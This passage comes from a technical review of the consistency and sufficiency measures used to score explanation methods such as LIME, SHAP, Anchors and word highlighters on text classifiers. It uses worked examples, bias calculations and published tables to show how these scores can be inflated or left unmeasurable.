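| Top Coefficient | 500 | 0 to 310 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| Anchors | 440 | 0 to 439 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| First Word | 390 | 260 to 389 | 0.50 to 0.61 |

Some of these extremes are unrealistic. If 389 reviews each began with a word that no other review began with, the other 611 would all have to begin with the same word. If only 260 reviews had a unique first word, the remaining 130 words would open 740 reviews, or between five and six each on average. That is plausible, since a few words such as "the" and "a" probably open a large share of the reviews.

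When two reviews share a Top Coefficient highlight, their predictions agree at least 69% of the time on average, compared with at most 61% for First Word. Top Coefficient's highlights therefore reveal more about the prediction, and its higher score is not just a result of how often its highlights repeat.

The consistency score for Anchors is inconclusive because its range overlaps with both of the others. The sufficiency estimate of 0.61 is better evidence, because it is 0.11 above what the empty highlight would get, and missing matches can only have lowered it.

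### Why the strongest word falls short of 1

Top Coefficient has full access to the model but still loses about 0.3 on each measure. Some of the loss comes from rare words. The model assigns weights to 15,888 words but was trained on only about 8,350 reviews, so many weights must be based on only a few reviews. If one of those words has the largest weight in a review, the highlight may not occur anywhere else in the sample. How often this happens depends on how strongly the training procedure discourages large weights, which the paper doesn't specify.

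A larger sample would recover part of this loss. If a highlight belongs to one review in 1,000, using all 2,087 reviews at once would have cut its chance of having no match from 37% to about 12%. Every highlighter except All Words would probably have scored higher, but Dasgupta and colleagues would have lost the five separate samples, which gave them a simple way to measure the spread.

The rest of the loss comes from reviews in which the other words together outweigh the strongest one. Suppose "great" has a weight of 1.5, "dull" −1.0 and "lifeless" −0.8, and all other words have weights of zero. The review "a great cast in a dull, lifeless film" then has a sum of −0.3, so the model classifies it as negative. Top Coefficient still marks "great" because 1.5 is the largest weight, so the same highlight appears on both positive and negative reviews.

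One outvoted review also lowers the scores of the others. Suppose "great" is the highlight for ten sampled reviews, nine positive and one negative. Each positive review agrees with eight of the other nine and scores 0.89, while the negative review agrees with none and scores zero. The average is 0.80, which is 0.20 lower than if all ten agreed.

We can't tell from the published scores how much of the loss comes from each cause, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. If no highlighted word were ever outvoted, 31% of the reviews would have to lack a match to produce a consistency of 0.69. If other words outvoted each highlighted word 10% of the time, the agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and 16% of the reviews would have to lack a match. At 15%, the agreement would be 0.745, and only 7% of the reviews would have to lack a match.

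The highlighter could avoid marking outvoted words by choosing the strongest word among those that favor the predicted class, which is "dull" in the example. Each word has the same weight in every review, so the highlighter would mark "great" only in reviews predicted positive and "dull" only in reviews predicted negative. True consistency would be 1, at least for a model that only adds up word weights. Sufficiency would still be lower, because "great" would also occur in reviews where the negative words outweighed the positive ones.

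This rule isn't obviously more faithful. "Great" has the largest weight in the example, and a reader who sees only "dull" would not learn that the strongest word in the review favored a positive label. Top Coefficient's highlight is accurate, but it loses consistency here because one word is not always enough to recover a prediction that depends on several. Still, "dull" is clearly the better answer for someone asking why the review was classified as negative.

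Top Coefficient's sufficiency is 0.71, only 0.02 higher than its consistency. A word that is the strongest in only one review may still occur in others that contain an even stronger word, so there are more matches for sufficiency than for consistency. The extra matches raise sufficiency, but agreement in those reviews is likely to be lower because the stronger word may have decided the prediction. First Word's sufficiency is 0.11 higher than its consistency, presumably because its agreement is already near one half and can't fall much further.

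The task probably accounts for little of the gap between 0.71 and 1. Weinbauer and colleagues calculated upper limits on sufficiency for SST-2, whose phrases come from the same collection of film reviews. Their lowest limit for any text was 0.86, despite the many sentence fragments in SST-2. The comparison is rough because they used true labels and unbroken phrases instead of a model's predictions and bags of words. Still, it suggests that allowing only one word per highlight lowers sufficiency more than the overlap between reviews does.

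Anchors scored 0.15 lower than Top Coefficient on consistency and 0.10 lower on sufficiency, although theory suggests the two should choose similar words. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that for neural network text classifiers, Anchors picks the words to which the output is most sensitive, after adjusting for how rare each word is. In a linear model, the sensitivity to a word is the word's weight. However, they assumed that Anchors searches every possible set of words. In practice it samples sets at random, so it may settle on a weaker word or add words that it doesn't need.

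### From one linear model to neural networks

The experiment covers one dataset and one linear model. It shows that the estimator can distinguish a highlighter that uses the model's weights from one that ignores the model. It is harder to say whether the same would hold for a neural network, where "not" can push one review towards negative and another towards positive. Highlighting "not" could be right both times and still get low consistency, so a low score would not necessarily mean that the highlighter was wrong.

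Dasgupta and colleagues write that the exact values are of secondary importance and that the measures are meant for comparing explainers. This is a reasonable defense of the odd 0.37, but only if the explainers repeat explanations about equally often. All Words ranks last in the estimates but would rank first, with a perfect score, if one could calculate the true values.

The ranking can also depend on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a set of census records into two populations and compared the consistency of four explainers. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). About 90% of the people in the first population were in the same income class, while the second was almost balanced. A ranking from one set of film reviews may therefore not hold for another.

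Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of these four highlighters on a neural sentiment classifier. The closest later work is *DISCRET*, which applied both measures to explanations of a transformer that estimates the effect of a treatment instead of classifying texts. In EEEC, a dataset of short sentences, the "treatment" is the gender of the person mentioned and the outcome is the mood of the sentence. Because the outputs are continuous, *DISCRET* divided their range into equal buckets and counted two outputs as the same prediction if they fell into the same bucket. The table shows the results for EEEC and for News, a dataset that describes news articles by 2,000 numerical features. The decision tree is a simple model trained to imitate the transformer. The last row is for *DISCRET*'s own rules, which explain its own predictions and not the transformer's.

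| Explainer | News, consistency | News, sufficiency | EEEC, consistency | EEEC, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Decision tree | 0.816 | 0.712 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| *DISCRET*'s rules | 0.982 | 0.697 | 0.974 | 0.926 |

Anchors' consistency of 0.000 on News suggests that its rules almost never repeated, so the estimator had nothing to compare. *DISCRET* instead takes the low consistency of methods like Anchors as a sign that they are rarely faithful. But Anchors' sufficiency of 0.391 means that at least 39% of the articles had a rule that also applied to some other article, and that many of those articles had the same prediction. If Anchors had often given two articles exactly the same rule, some of those pairs should also have had the same prediction, which would have raised consistency above zero.

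For EEEC, both of Anchors' scores are close to zero, which could mean that its rules had almost no matches or that the matches had different predictions. *DISCRET* doesn't report how many distinct rules each method produced or test a trivial explainer, so we can't tell from its tables which is true. The decision tree's consistency and sufficiency on News should be equal, because a text receives a tree's rule exactly when the rule applies to it. The table lists them as 0.816 and 0.712, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

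## Highlighting every word

In the movie-review experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated a score of 0 for All Words on two measures, though it would score 1 on both under the measures' definitions. Those definitions give too high a score to a highlighter that copies its input. The estimate has a different fault, because an explainer that was wrong every time could also score 0.

### Why copying the text earns a high score

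All Words gives two reviews the same highlight only if they contain the same words. The linear model in the experiment uses only those words, so it gives both reviews the same prediction, and consistency is 1. A neural network that uses word order could classify "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" differently, but consistency would still be 1 if the highlight recorded each word's position. All Words would then have perfect consistency for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text, whether it was an excellent sentiment classifier or one that assigned labels arbitrarily.

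If a highlight applies wherever its words occur, All Words has a sufficiency slightly below 1 on the six short reviews used earlier. The highlight of review 1, "a great film" (positive), also applies to review 4, "not a great film" (negative), so review 1 has a local sufficiency of 1/2. The words of the other five reviews never all occur in another review, so each scores 1, and the average is 5.5/6, or 0.92. All Words gets exactly 1 only if a full-text highlight applies to that text alone. On real reviews the difference is probably small, because few sentences contain every word of another.

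Marking more words can lower the score. For review 1, the single word "great" has a local sufficiency of 2/3, because two of the three reviews containing it are positive. Adding "film" to the highlight excludes one of the positive reviews, "a great cast", but keeps the negative one, so the score falls to 1/2. Over all six reviews, however, All Words does slightly better than the key-word highlighter, which scored 0.89.

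*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation trivial if the explainer would have given the same one for every classifier that one considers possible and that makes the observed prediction for this text. Such an explanation adds no information about the classifier beyond its prediction. All Words and First Word always give trivial explanations, because each marks the same words in a text for every classifier.

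Günther and colleagues' other example of a trivial explanation only repeats the prediction, as in "positive, because positive". They call it perfectly faithful, since it depends on the model and the text, but obviously useless. Its consistency is 1, and because a two-class task has only two such explanations, even a small sample would give an estimate of 1. The estimator therefore can't be relied on to give empty explanations low scores, even though it does so for All Words.

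The definitions are defensible. Dasgupta and colleagues want explanations to make sense to people and to reflect the model accurately, but they designed their measures to test only accuracy. On that view, All Words deserves its score, and its length is a separate problem. That defense holds as long as people don't use the score alone to choose an explainer, because they would then choose one that highlights the whole review over one that highlights only "great".

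### Why the estimate is zero

If the six reviews are a sample, no highlight has a match for consistency. For sufficiency, only review 1 has a match, which is review 4, and the predictions for the two reviews differ. Both estimates are therefore zero. For sufficiency, one of the six zeros comes from this failed comparison and the other five come from missing matches.

The same confusion can affect an entire experiment. Suppose a highlighter produces each highlight for exactly two reviews, one positive and one negative. Its true consistency is 0.5, the chance level for balanced classes. If a sample contains both members of every pair, each review's only match has the opposite label, so the estimate is zero. The estimate for All Words is also zero, but its sample contains no evidence for or against consistency.

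The estimator is conservative, which helps avoid endorsing an explainer without evidence but makes it unsuitable for deciding whether to reject one. Reporting the share of matched texts separately from their average agreement would solve this problem. The paired highlighter would have 100% of texts matched and an average agreement of 0. For consistency, All Words would have 0% matched and no agreement to report.

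### Two explainers that no sample can tell apart

Even a better estimator could not measure the score of All Words, because two explainers can have different true scores and still look the same in any finite sample (Claim 2 of the paper).

1. Imagine an infinite collection of texts, so large that the chance of drawing any particular one is zero. The classifier labels half of them positive and half negative.
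2. Explainer A gives every text its own explanation, which applies to no other text. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1.
3. Explainer B divides the texts into pairs, each with one positive and one negative text, and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. A text drawn from a pair agrees with a given member half the time, so both scores are 0.5.
4. Draw any finite number of texts. The chance that both members of a pair are among them is zero, so with either explainer all the explanations in the sample are different.
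5. A method that only checks which explanations match must give A and B the same score. Whatever score it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

The paper calls such an explainer unverifiable. All Words corresponds to explainer A, and the sample does not rule out explainer B.

The proof assumes an auditor can compare explanations but not read them. Real highlights are readable, so anyone who saw that each one was an entire review would recognize All Words immediately. The claim is more worrying for highlights that look reasonable but never repeat.

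Real collections of texts are also finite, but this makes little difference. With a billion pairs of texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts would include a complete pair about once in 4,000 attempts. A sample would need about 53,000 texts to have an even chance of including one. That pair would be enough to tell B from A, but the paper's estimator would still return zero for both because the pair's two members disagree.

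### How repetition makes the score measurable

All Words is an extreme case. The decision-tree experiment on the Adult dataset of census records shows what happens as explanations become more varied. A decision tree checks an input against a series of conditions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction, and the explanation is the list of conditions that led to that leaf. The true scores were 1, so any lower estimate must come from leaves that contain only one sampled input.

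Dasgupta and colleagues trained six trees, with 64 to 2,048 leaves, on two thirds of the 48,842 records and drew their samples from the rest. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate for the smallest tree, but the largest tree required 4,300 records to reach 0.9.

This roughly matches the formula for the estimator's bias. If all 2,048 leaves were equally common, 4,300 records would give an average estimate of 0.88, and reaching 0.9 would take about 4,700. When explanations are equally common, reaching 0.9 takes 2.3 records per explanation, so a tree with 64 equally common leaves would need only about 150. The pattern was similar on five other datasets. It also held for nearest-neighbor models, which classify an input by its most similar training examples and can offer those examples as the explanation.

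By the same rule, a highlight that matches one text in a billion would require 2.3 billion texts. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, a checkable explainer must sort many inputs into far fewer explanations. All Words lacks this property, which they call compression.

They suggest adding some compression afterwards by treating nearly identical explanations as the same. This helps with SHAP, whose unrounded scores rarely repeat. With All Words, two reviews would match if they shared most of their words. The estimate would rise, but it would only measure how often the classifier gives similar reviews the same label, which we can measure without an explainer.

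### How much data an audit needs

The same problem arises for the explanations that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study, which describe a region of the data. An explainer can shrink the region until it contains only the input, which is the equivalent of All Words for text. The explanation then has an error rate of zero, but they call it worthless because it adds nothing to the prediction.

The sample that an auditor needs depends on λ, the share of the data in the smallest region, and on the tolerance γ, the error rate at which an explanation counts as bad. It also depends on two margins of error: ε₁ is the margin for the tolerance, as a proportion of γ, and ε₂ is the margin for the estimated share of bad explanations. Let ε be the larger of the two. The lower bound says that for any auditing method, there is a classifier and an explainer for which the method fails at least a third of the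 time if the sample size n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The upper bound says that some method succeeds with a sample of roughly

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

apart from constants and logarithms. For small regions, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. In the proof c₁ is 8, so with ε at 0.01 the exponent in the lower bound is 0.92. Making the smallest region 1,000 times smaller then multiplies the lower bound by about 575.

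The lower bound is stronger than Claim 2 because it holds even when explanations have some matches. The proof divides the data into regions and assigns each region an error rate from one of two lists. With both margins at 0.01, half of the rates on one list and 54% of those on the other exceed the tolerance. The two lists have the same average, the same average square, and so on up to the 23rd power, so an auditor who sees up to 23 inputs from each region learns nothing about which list the rates came from.

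To prove the upper bound, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg split the sample in two and use one part to check the explanations given for the other. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish error rates below 0.05 from those above 0.15, and to estimate the share of bad explanations to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. The constants in their algorithm require nearly 2,000 matching inputs for each explanation. If the rarest highlight applies to one review in 1,000, the auditor needs about 2 million reviews. A smaller sample might be enough in practice, since the proof shows only that this many is sufficient.

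The lower bound assumes continuous data, meaning that every possible input has at least one measurement whose exact value has zero probability of occurring in another input, as with body weight measured to unlimited precision. Bag-of-words text doesn't meet this condition, because most reviews have a count of zero for most words. The upper bound doesn't require continuous data, so it covers text. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude data with repeated values because such data includes some very easy cases, such as a population with only one possible input. Movie reviews are not easy in this sense, because whole reviews rarely recur.

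For some data, a simple explanation can be accurate only if it covers a very small region. In another theorem, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that separates the classes with a flat boundary inside a ball around the point either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of measurements. With 20 measurements, that is less than one input in a billion, which makes the explanation impossible to check.

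### Coverage as a companion to the scores

The coverage of a highlight is the probability that it applies to a randomly chosen text. It is q in the formula for the estimator's bias, so it determines the expected number of matches in a sample. It also shows how broadly a highlight applies beyond the text it came from. The table gives the average coverage for the six reviews. It includes two trivial highlighters, one that marks nothing and one that marks the rarest word in each review. The estimates treat the six reviews as a sample, while the other two columns treat them as the whole population.

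| Highlighter | Sufficiency | Estimated sufficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest word | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All words | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Key word | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| First word | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| No words | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Coverage can't fall below 1/6, or 0.17, because each highlight applies at least to its own review. All Words is barely above that minimum, so we can learn very little from its sufficiency of 0.92 about how the classifier treats other reviews. High coverage alone doesn't make an explainer good, since an empty highlight has the maximum coverage. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise treat the size of a region as a property to report, not a score to maximize. The fairest comparison is between explainers with similar coverage.

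An example from the Adult dataset shows that sufficiency can rise as coverage falls. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors twice on the record of a 38-year-old farm worker whom the model predicted to earn no more than $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the resulting rule applied to 7,438 test records, 95% of which had the same prediction. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule had more conditions and applied to only 1,690 records, 98% of which had the same prediction. The stricter rule gained three percentage points of sufficiency but lost more than three quarters of its coverage, and someone who saw only the sufficiency scores would choose it without knowing about the lost coverage.

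Anchors already takes coverage into account. Ribeiro and colleagues define the best anchor as the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold, so a rule containing every word would be chosen only if no broader rule was precise enough. However, they measure coverage on altered copies of the input, and the share of those copies that contain "not" and "bad" can be very different from the share of real reviews that do. An audit based on real reviews needs the share of real reviews.

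Günther and colleagues give a theoretical reason to care about coverage. They call an explanation informative if the classifiers consistent with it are less able, as a set, to fit random labels. A rule with a sufficiency of exactly 1 and coverage above zero is informative even if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. A rule with a sufficiency of 0.99 is not, because such a tree could put the exceptions anywhere in the region the rule covers. This standard is very strict, since a rule that is right 99% of the time is useful to anyone who expects typical inputs. The theorem also assumes continuous data, where a single input has a probability of zero. Every possible review has a probability above zero, so a rule for text is useful only if it also covers other reviews.

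Two of the three people who proposed consistency and sufficiency later made coverage an explicit goal. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bank telling a loan applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant was using exactly 34.12% of the available credit. That explanation could be fully sufficient, but it is of little use. An explanation that applied to everyone above 20% would show the applicant what to change.

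Frost and colleagues design a model that explains only some of its decisions. A short list of rules makes the decision when one of them applies, so the explanations in those cases are fully sufficient. A neural network handles the remaining cases without an explanation. In their example of classifying breast masses on mammograms as benign or malignant, three rules cover 63% of the test cases. The combined model is 79% accurate, within one percentage point of the network alone.

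Here, coverage instead means the share of inputs that get any explanation. All Words would score 100%, since it explains every review. The 63% is impressive because it takes only three rules, and Frost and colleagues report the number of rules for this reason. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) extend the approach to trees. On a dataset of bird photographs, a tree of depth 8 gave sufficient explanations for 57% of the data and passed the rest to a black-box model. The combined system matched the accuracy of one that used a 60,000-parameter network in place of the tree. A tree of that depth has at most 256 leaves, so many photographs must share an explanation.

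Some ways of inflating a score don't show up in coverage. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tests general claims about the SHAP scores of a sentiment classifier, such as that words more positive than "memorable" have scores between 0.48 and 1. This claim covers 1.6% of the words in the data and is true for only 3.1% of those. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 makes it true for 90.4% of them, with the same coverage, but so vague that it is barely informative. *ExSum* therefore reports a third number, sharpness, which falls from 99.8% to 28.6%. A highlighter's score can't be inflated in the same way, because the claim attached to a highlight is always a single predicted class. The score can be inflated only by narrowing the set of texts to which the claim applies.

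### Limits on length and access to the model

A simpler repair is to limit the length of highlights, but this doesn't solve the underlying problem. A limit of one word rules out All Words except on one-word reviews, and shorter highlights usually apply to more texts. However, the rarest-word highlighter in the table meets this limit while ignoring the model. It marks one word in each of the six reviews ("great", "cast", "dull", "not", "plot" and "moves"), and its sufficiency of 0.94 is the highest that any highlighter could reach on this corpus. Its consistency is 1 because no two reviews share a highlight. A rare word can identify a review almost as well as its full text can, so a length limit needs to be combined with a minimum coverage.

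Access to the model addresses the problem of missing matches. Instead of waiting for another review that contains "a great film", an auditor can submit "not a great film" to show that the highlight doesn't guarantee a positive prediction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect companies to resist publishing valuable models, so they propose giving access to a third-party auditor.

Texts written for an audit can differ from those the model normally receives, and both scores depend on how often each text occurs in practice. An auditor could make any highlight look bad by adding "not" to every review, or make it look good by adding only neutral words. Being able to query the model also doesn't change how the scores are defined. With unlimited queries, the auditor could replace the estimate of zero for All Words with accurate scores, which for the six reviews would be 1 for consistency and 0.92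 for sufficiency.

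## LIME, SHAP and Anchors under the two measures

LIME, SHAP and Anchors explain a prediction by running the classifier on altered copies of the text. LIME and SHAP give each word a score, while Anchors returns a rule. This difference matters for the two measures because it is clear how to apply a rule to other texts, but not how to apply a list of scores.

### The three methods on one review

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested explainers on classifiers simple enough to see which words matter. One classifier outputs 1 (positive) if a text contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. The review "Good food, not bad" meets both conditions, and the word "food" does not affect the output.

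Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the software treats a text:

1. Pick how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, with equal probability. Choose the words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Do this 5,000 times.
2. Run the classifier on each shortened copy.
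3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how much of the text is left. For a four-word review, the weight is 0.87 with one word missing, 0.50 with two missing, 0.14 with three missing and almost zero with none left.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

With enough copies, "good" gets 0.62, "not" and "bad" get 0.34 each, and "food" gets 0.14. The score for "food" is an error, since the word is irrelevant. A sum of word scores can't reproduce an either-or rule, and in such a short text some of the resulting error ends up in the score for "food". Lopardo and Garreau found only negligible scores for irrelevant words with this classifier, so the error probably shrinks in longer reviews.

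The scores also depend on the bandwidth, the setting that controls how quickly the weights fall. If every copy counted equally, "good" would get 0.77 and "not" 0.27. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

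*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It starts with no words and adds them one at a time, crediting each word with the resulting change in output. A word's score is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, only the order of "good", "not" and "bad" matters, which gives six orders to consider. "Good" changes the output from 0 to 1 in four of them, the exceptions being the two in which "not" and "bad" both come before it. "Not" changes the output only in the order "bad", "not", "good", and "bad" changes it only in the order "not", "bad", "good". The scores are therefore 4/6 for "good", 1/6 each for "not" and "bad", and zero for "food".

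In general, the score of word i in a text of M words is its Shapley value,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum is over all sets S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

A user has to define v(S), since most classifiers can't process a text with unknown words. The example deletes the unknown words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options, such as averaging the output over replacements drawn from other inputs, or only from inputs that share the known words. These two averages are equal only if the features are independent, which words are not.

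A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, so Lundberg and Lee proposed a shortcut, Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy with only one word left gets the same weight as a copy with one word missing, and the fit must be exact for the full text and the empty one.

Anchors looks for a short set of words that is enough to keep the prediction the same. To test a set, the software keeps its words and replaces each other word with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2. The set's precision is the share of these copies that get the original prediction. The search starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step, until it finds sets whose precision passes a threshold, usually 0.95. In the example, the empty set and "food"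 each have a precision of 0.625, "not" and "bad" each have 0.75, and "good" has 1. Anchors returns "good" rather than the pair "not" and "bad", which also has a precision of 1 but is longer.

| Word | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.62 | 0.67 | marked |
| food | 0.14 | 0.00 | |
| not | 0.34 | 0.17 | |
| bad | 0.34 | 0.17 | |

This classifier labels every text containing "good" as positive, so Anchors marks "good" and leaves out "not" and "bad". Lopardo and Garreau point out that users might expect LIME and Anchors to mark the same words, since all three seem to matter here. "Good" alone and the full set of three words both score 1 on sufficiency, because both include "good".

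### Why SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory

SHAP's scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, which is the output when no words are known. In the example, 4/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1, and the constant is 0. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP has a consistency of 1. If two texts have the same scores, their sums are equal, so the model's outputs and predicted classes are too. The proof also covers Kernel SHAP, whose individual scores are approximate but whose sum is exact.

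SHAP's perfect consistency is not evidence that it attributes the output to the right words, because the proof uses only the sum of the scores and not how SHAP divides it among the words. A degenerate explainer that gave the whole sum to the first word and zero to every other word would also be perfectly consistent, but its scores would reveal only the model's output, not which words produced it.

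Lundberg and Lee defend the division with a different property, which they also call consistency. If a model changes so that a word adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score should not fall. They prove that only Shapley values have this property, add up correctly and give absent features a score of zero. The first-word explainer lacks this property because its score for the first word can fall when a different word loses influence.

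The proof also requires the constant to be the same for every text. This may not hold for a neural network if "no words known" means a row of placeholders as long as the text, because the network's output for ten placeholders may differ from its output for twenty. Two reviews of different lengths could then get different outputs even though their scores have the same sum.

Consistency can have little to do with the quality of an explanation, as gradients show. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a gradient doesn't determine the output without an offset. For a bag-of-words linear model, the gradient is the list of word weights, which is the same for every review. Because the decoder used to measure consistency receives only the explanation, not the review, the gradient's consistency is at chance level, even though anyone with the review, the weights and the model's constant could calculate the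 prediction exactly.

### Why LIME is not

LIME's scores don't have to add up to any particular value. For "Good food, not bad", the scores and the linear model's constant (−0.07) add up to about 1.4, but the classifier's output is 1. Two texts can therefore have the same LIME scores but different predictions.

Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrate this with an XOR classifier of points with two coordinates, which predicts class 1 if the coordinates have the same sign and class 0 if they don't. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) are in different classes, but LIME gives both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 for the second coordinate and zero for the first. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, because the first coordinate is so far from zero that small changes don't affect its sign. Only the second coordinate can then change the class.

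However, the example depends on which class LIME explains. A larger second coordinate favors class 1 near the first point and class 0 near the second, so both scores can be positive only if LIME explains each point's predicted class. If it explained class 1 for both points, the scores would have opposite signs, and a reader could tell the points apart.

SHAP would fail in the same way if it explained each point's own class. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each is positive half the time. The probability of the correct class stays at 0.5 when one sign is known and rises to 1 when both are. SHAP would then give 0.25 to each coordinate of both points, so the explanations would be identical. The guarantee holds only if SHAP explains the same class for every input, so the XOR example by itself doesn't show a difference between the two methods.

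LIME and SHAP do give different scores in the following text example. A classifier outputs 1 if "good", "not" and "bad" all occur in that order, and 0 otherwise, so it classifies "good, not bad" as positive and "bad, not good" as negative. In Mardaoui and Garreau's description of LIME, every altered copy of a review lacks at least one word. The classifier therefore outputs 0 for every copy of both reviews, and all of LIME's scores are zero. SHAP also uses the full text, and gives each word 1/3 in the first review and 0 in the second.

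### Which other texts the scores apply to

Sufficiency requires knowing which other texts an explanation applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues evaluate LIME and SHAP only for consistency.

Any result would depend heavily on how we assume readers apply the scores. In their Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers who use explanations to predict a model's output on new records. They used three datasets, on incomes, reoffending and loans, and three models for each. The simulated readers were right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time when they applied LIME's linear model to every new record, and between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time when they used an anchor only when its conditions held.

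LIME readers did as well as the Anchors readers if they made predictions only when LIME's linear model gave a high enough probability. The necessary cutoff ranged from 67% to 91%, and the researchers had to use the test answers to find it. At equal precision, neither method consistently covered more records. With logistic regression, LIME covered 21.6% of the income records and Anchors 10.7%, while on the loan records LIME covered 12.2% and Anchors 28.6%. The same LIME explanations could therefore have a "sufficiency" of 0.7 or 0.95, depending on how selective the imagined reader is.

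Readers seem to apply LIME explanations to too many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. After seeing one LIME explanation of an income prediction, the students made a prediction for 89% of new cases and were right in 68% of those. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction for only 43% of cases but were always right.

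Another solution is to keep only the top-scoring words and treat them as a rule. This makes sufficiency well defined, but without the scores, SHAP is no longer guaranteed to be perfectly consistent. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its count in the text and its average count. A rare word has an average count near zero, so its score is close to its weight. Marking the word with the highest SHAP score would therefore often highlight the same word as Top Coefficient, whose estimated consistency on movie reviews was only 0.69.

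A highlight made this way can have high sufficiency even when it shows that the classifier is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper describes a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. If the classifier's predictions followed the labels, the highlight "Posting" would have a sufficiency of about 0.99, which would be a reason to trust the explanation but not the classifier.

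### How rounding sets the score

SHAP's true consistency is 1, but Dasgupta and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0 to 0.03 on six datasets of numerical and categorical records. Unrounded scores almost never repeat, so the estimator had almost no matching explanations to compare, as with All Words. The researchers then tried several ways of simplifying the scores so that more explanations would match.

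| Dataset | Classes | Unrounded | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only | Signs of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Heart | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Covtype | 7 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Avila | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Chess | 17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

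With the model and SHAP unchanged, the estimate on Adult, the census data, rises from 0.02 to 0.95 when SHAP values are rounded to one decimal. On Chess, it stays at zero after the same rounding because almost every record still has its own explanation, but it rises to 0.33 when only the signs are kept.

The 0.95 estimates the consistency of a different explainer, which outputs SHAP scores rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. SHAP's own consistency is 1 by proof, but that guarantee does not extend to the rounded scores. Rounding down turns 0.09 into 0 and −0.01 into −0.1, so each score can lose almost 0.1. With Adult's 14 features, the sum can be off by almost 1.4, which is more than the whole range of a probability. The rounded scores still reveal the prediction well, but this is an empirical finding about this dataset and model.

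Rounding to one decimal instead of two merges groups of records, which can lower the true consistency but not raise it, and gives more records a match, which raises the estimate. With no rounding, the estimate is near zero because nothing matches. With extreme rounding, every record gets the same explanation and the estimate falls to the chance level. This probably happened with LIME on Chess, where the estimate is 0.11 with either one or two decimals and there are almost no distinct explanations, as expected if nearly all the scores rounded to the same values. If 0.11 is the chance level for Chess, SHAP's 0.33 is about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

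The choice of rounding can also decide which explainer wins:

| Dataset | Simplification | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | One decimal | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Adult | Signs only | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Bank marketing | One decimal | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Bank marketing | Signs only | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Heart | One decimal | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Heart | Signs of top five | 0.39 | 0.46 |

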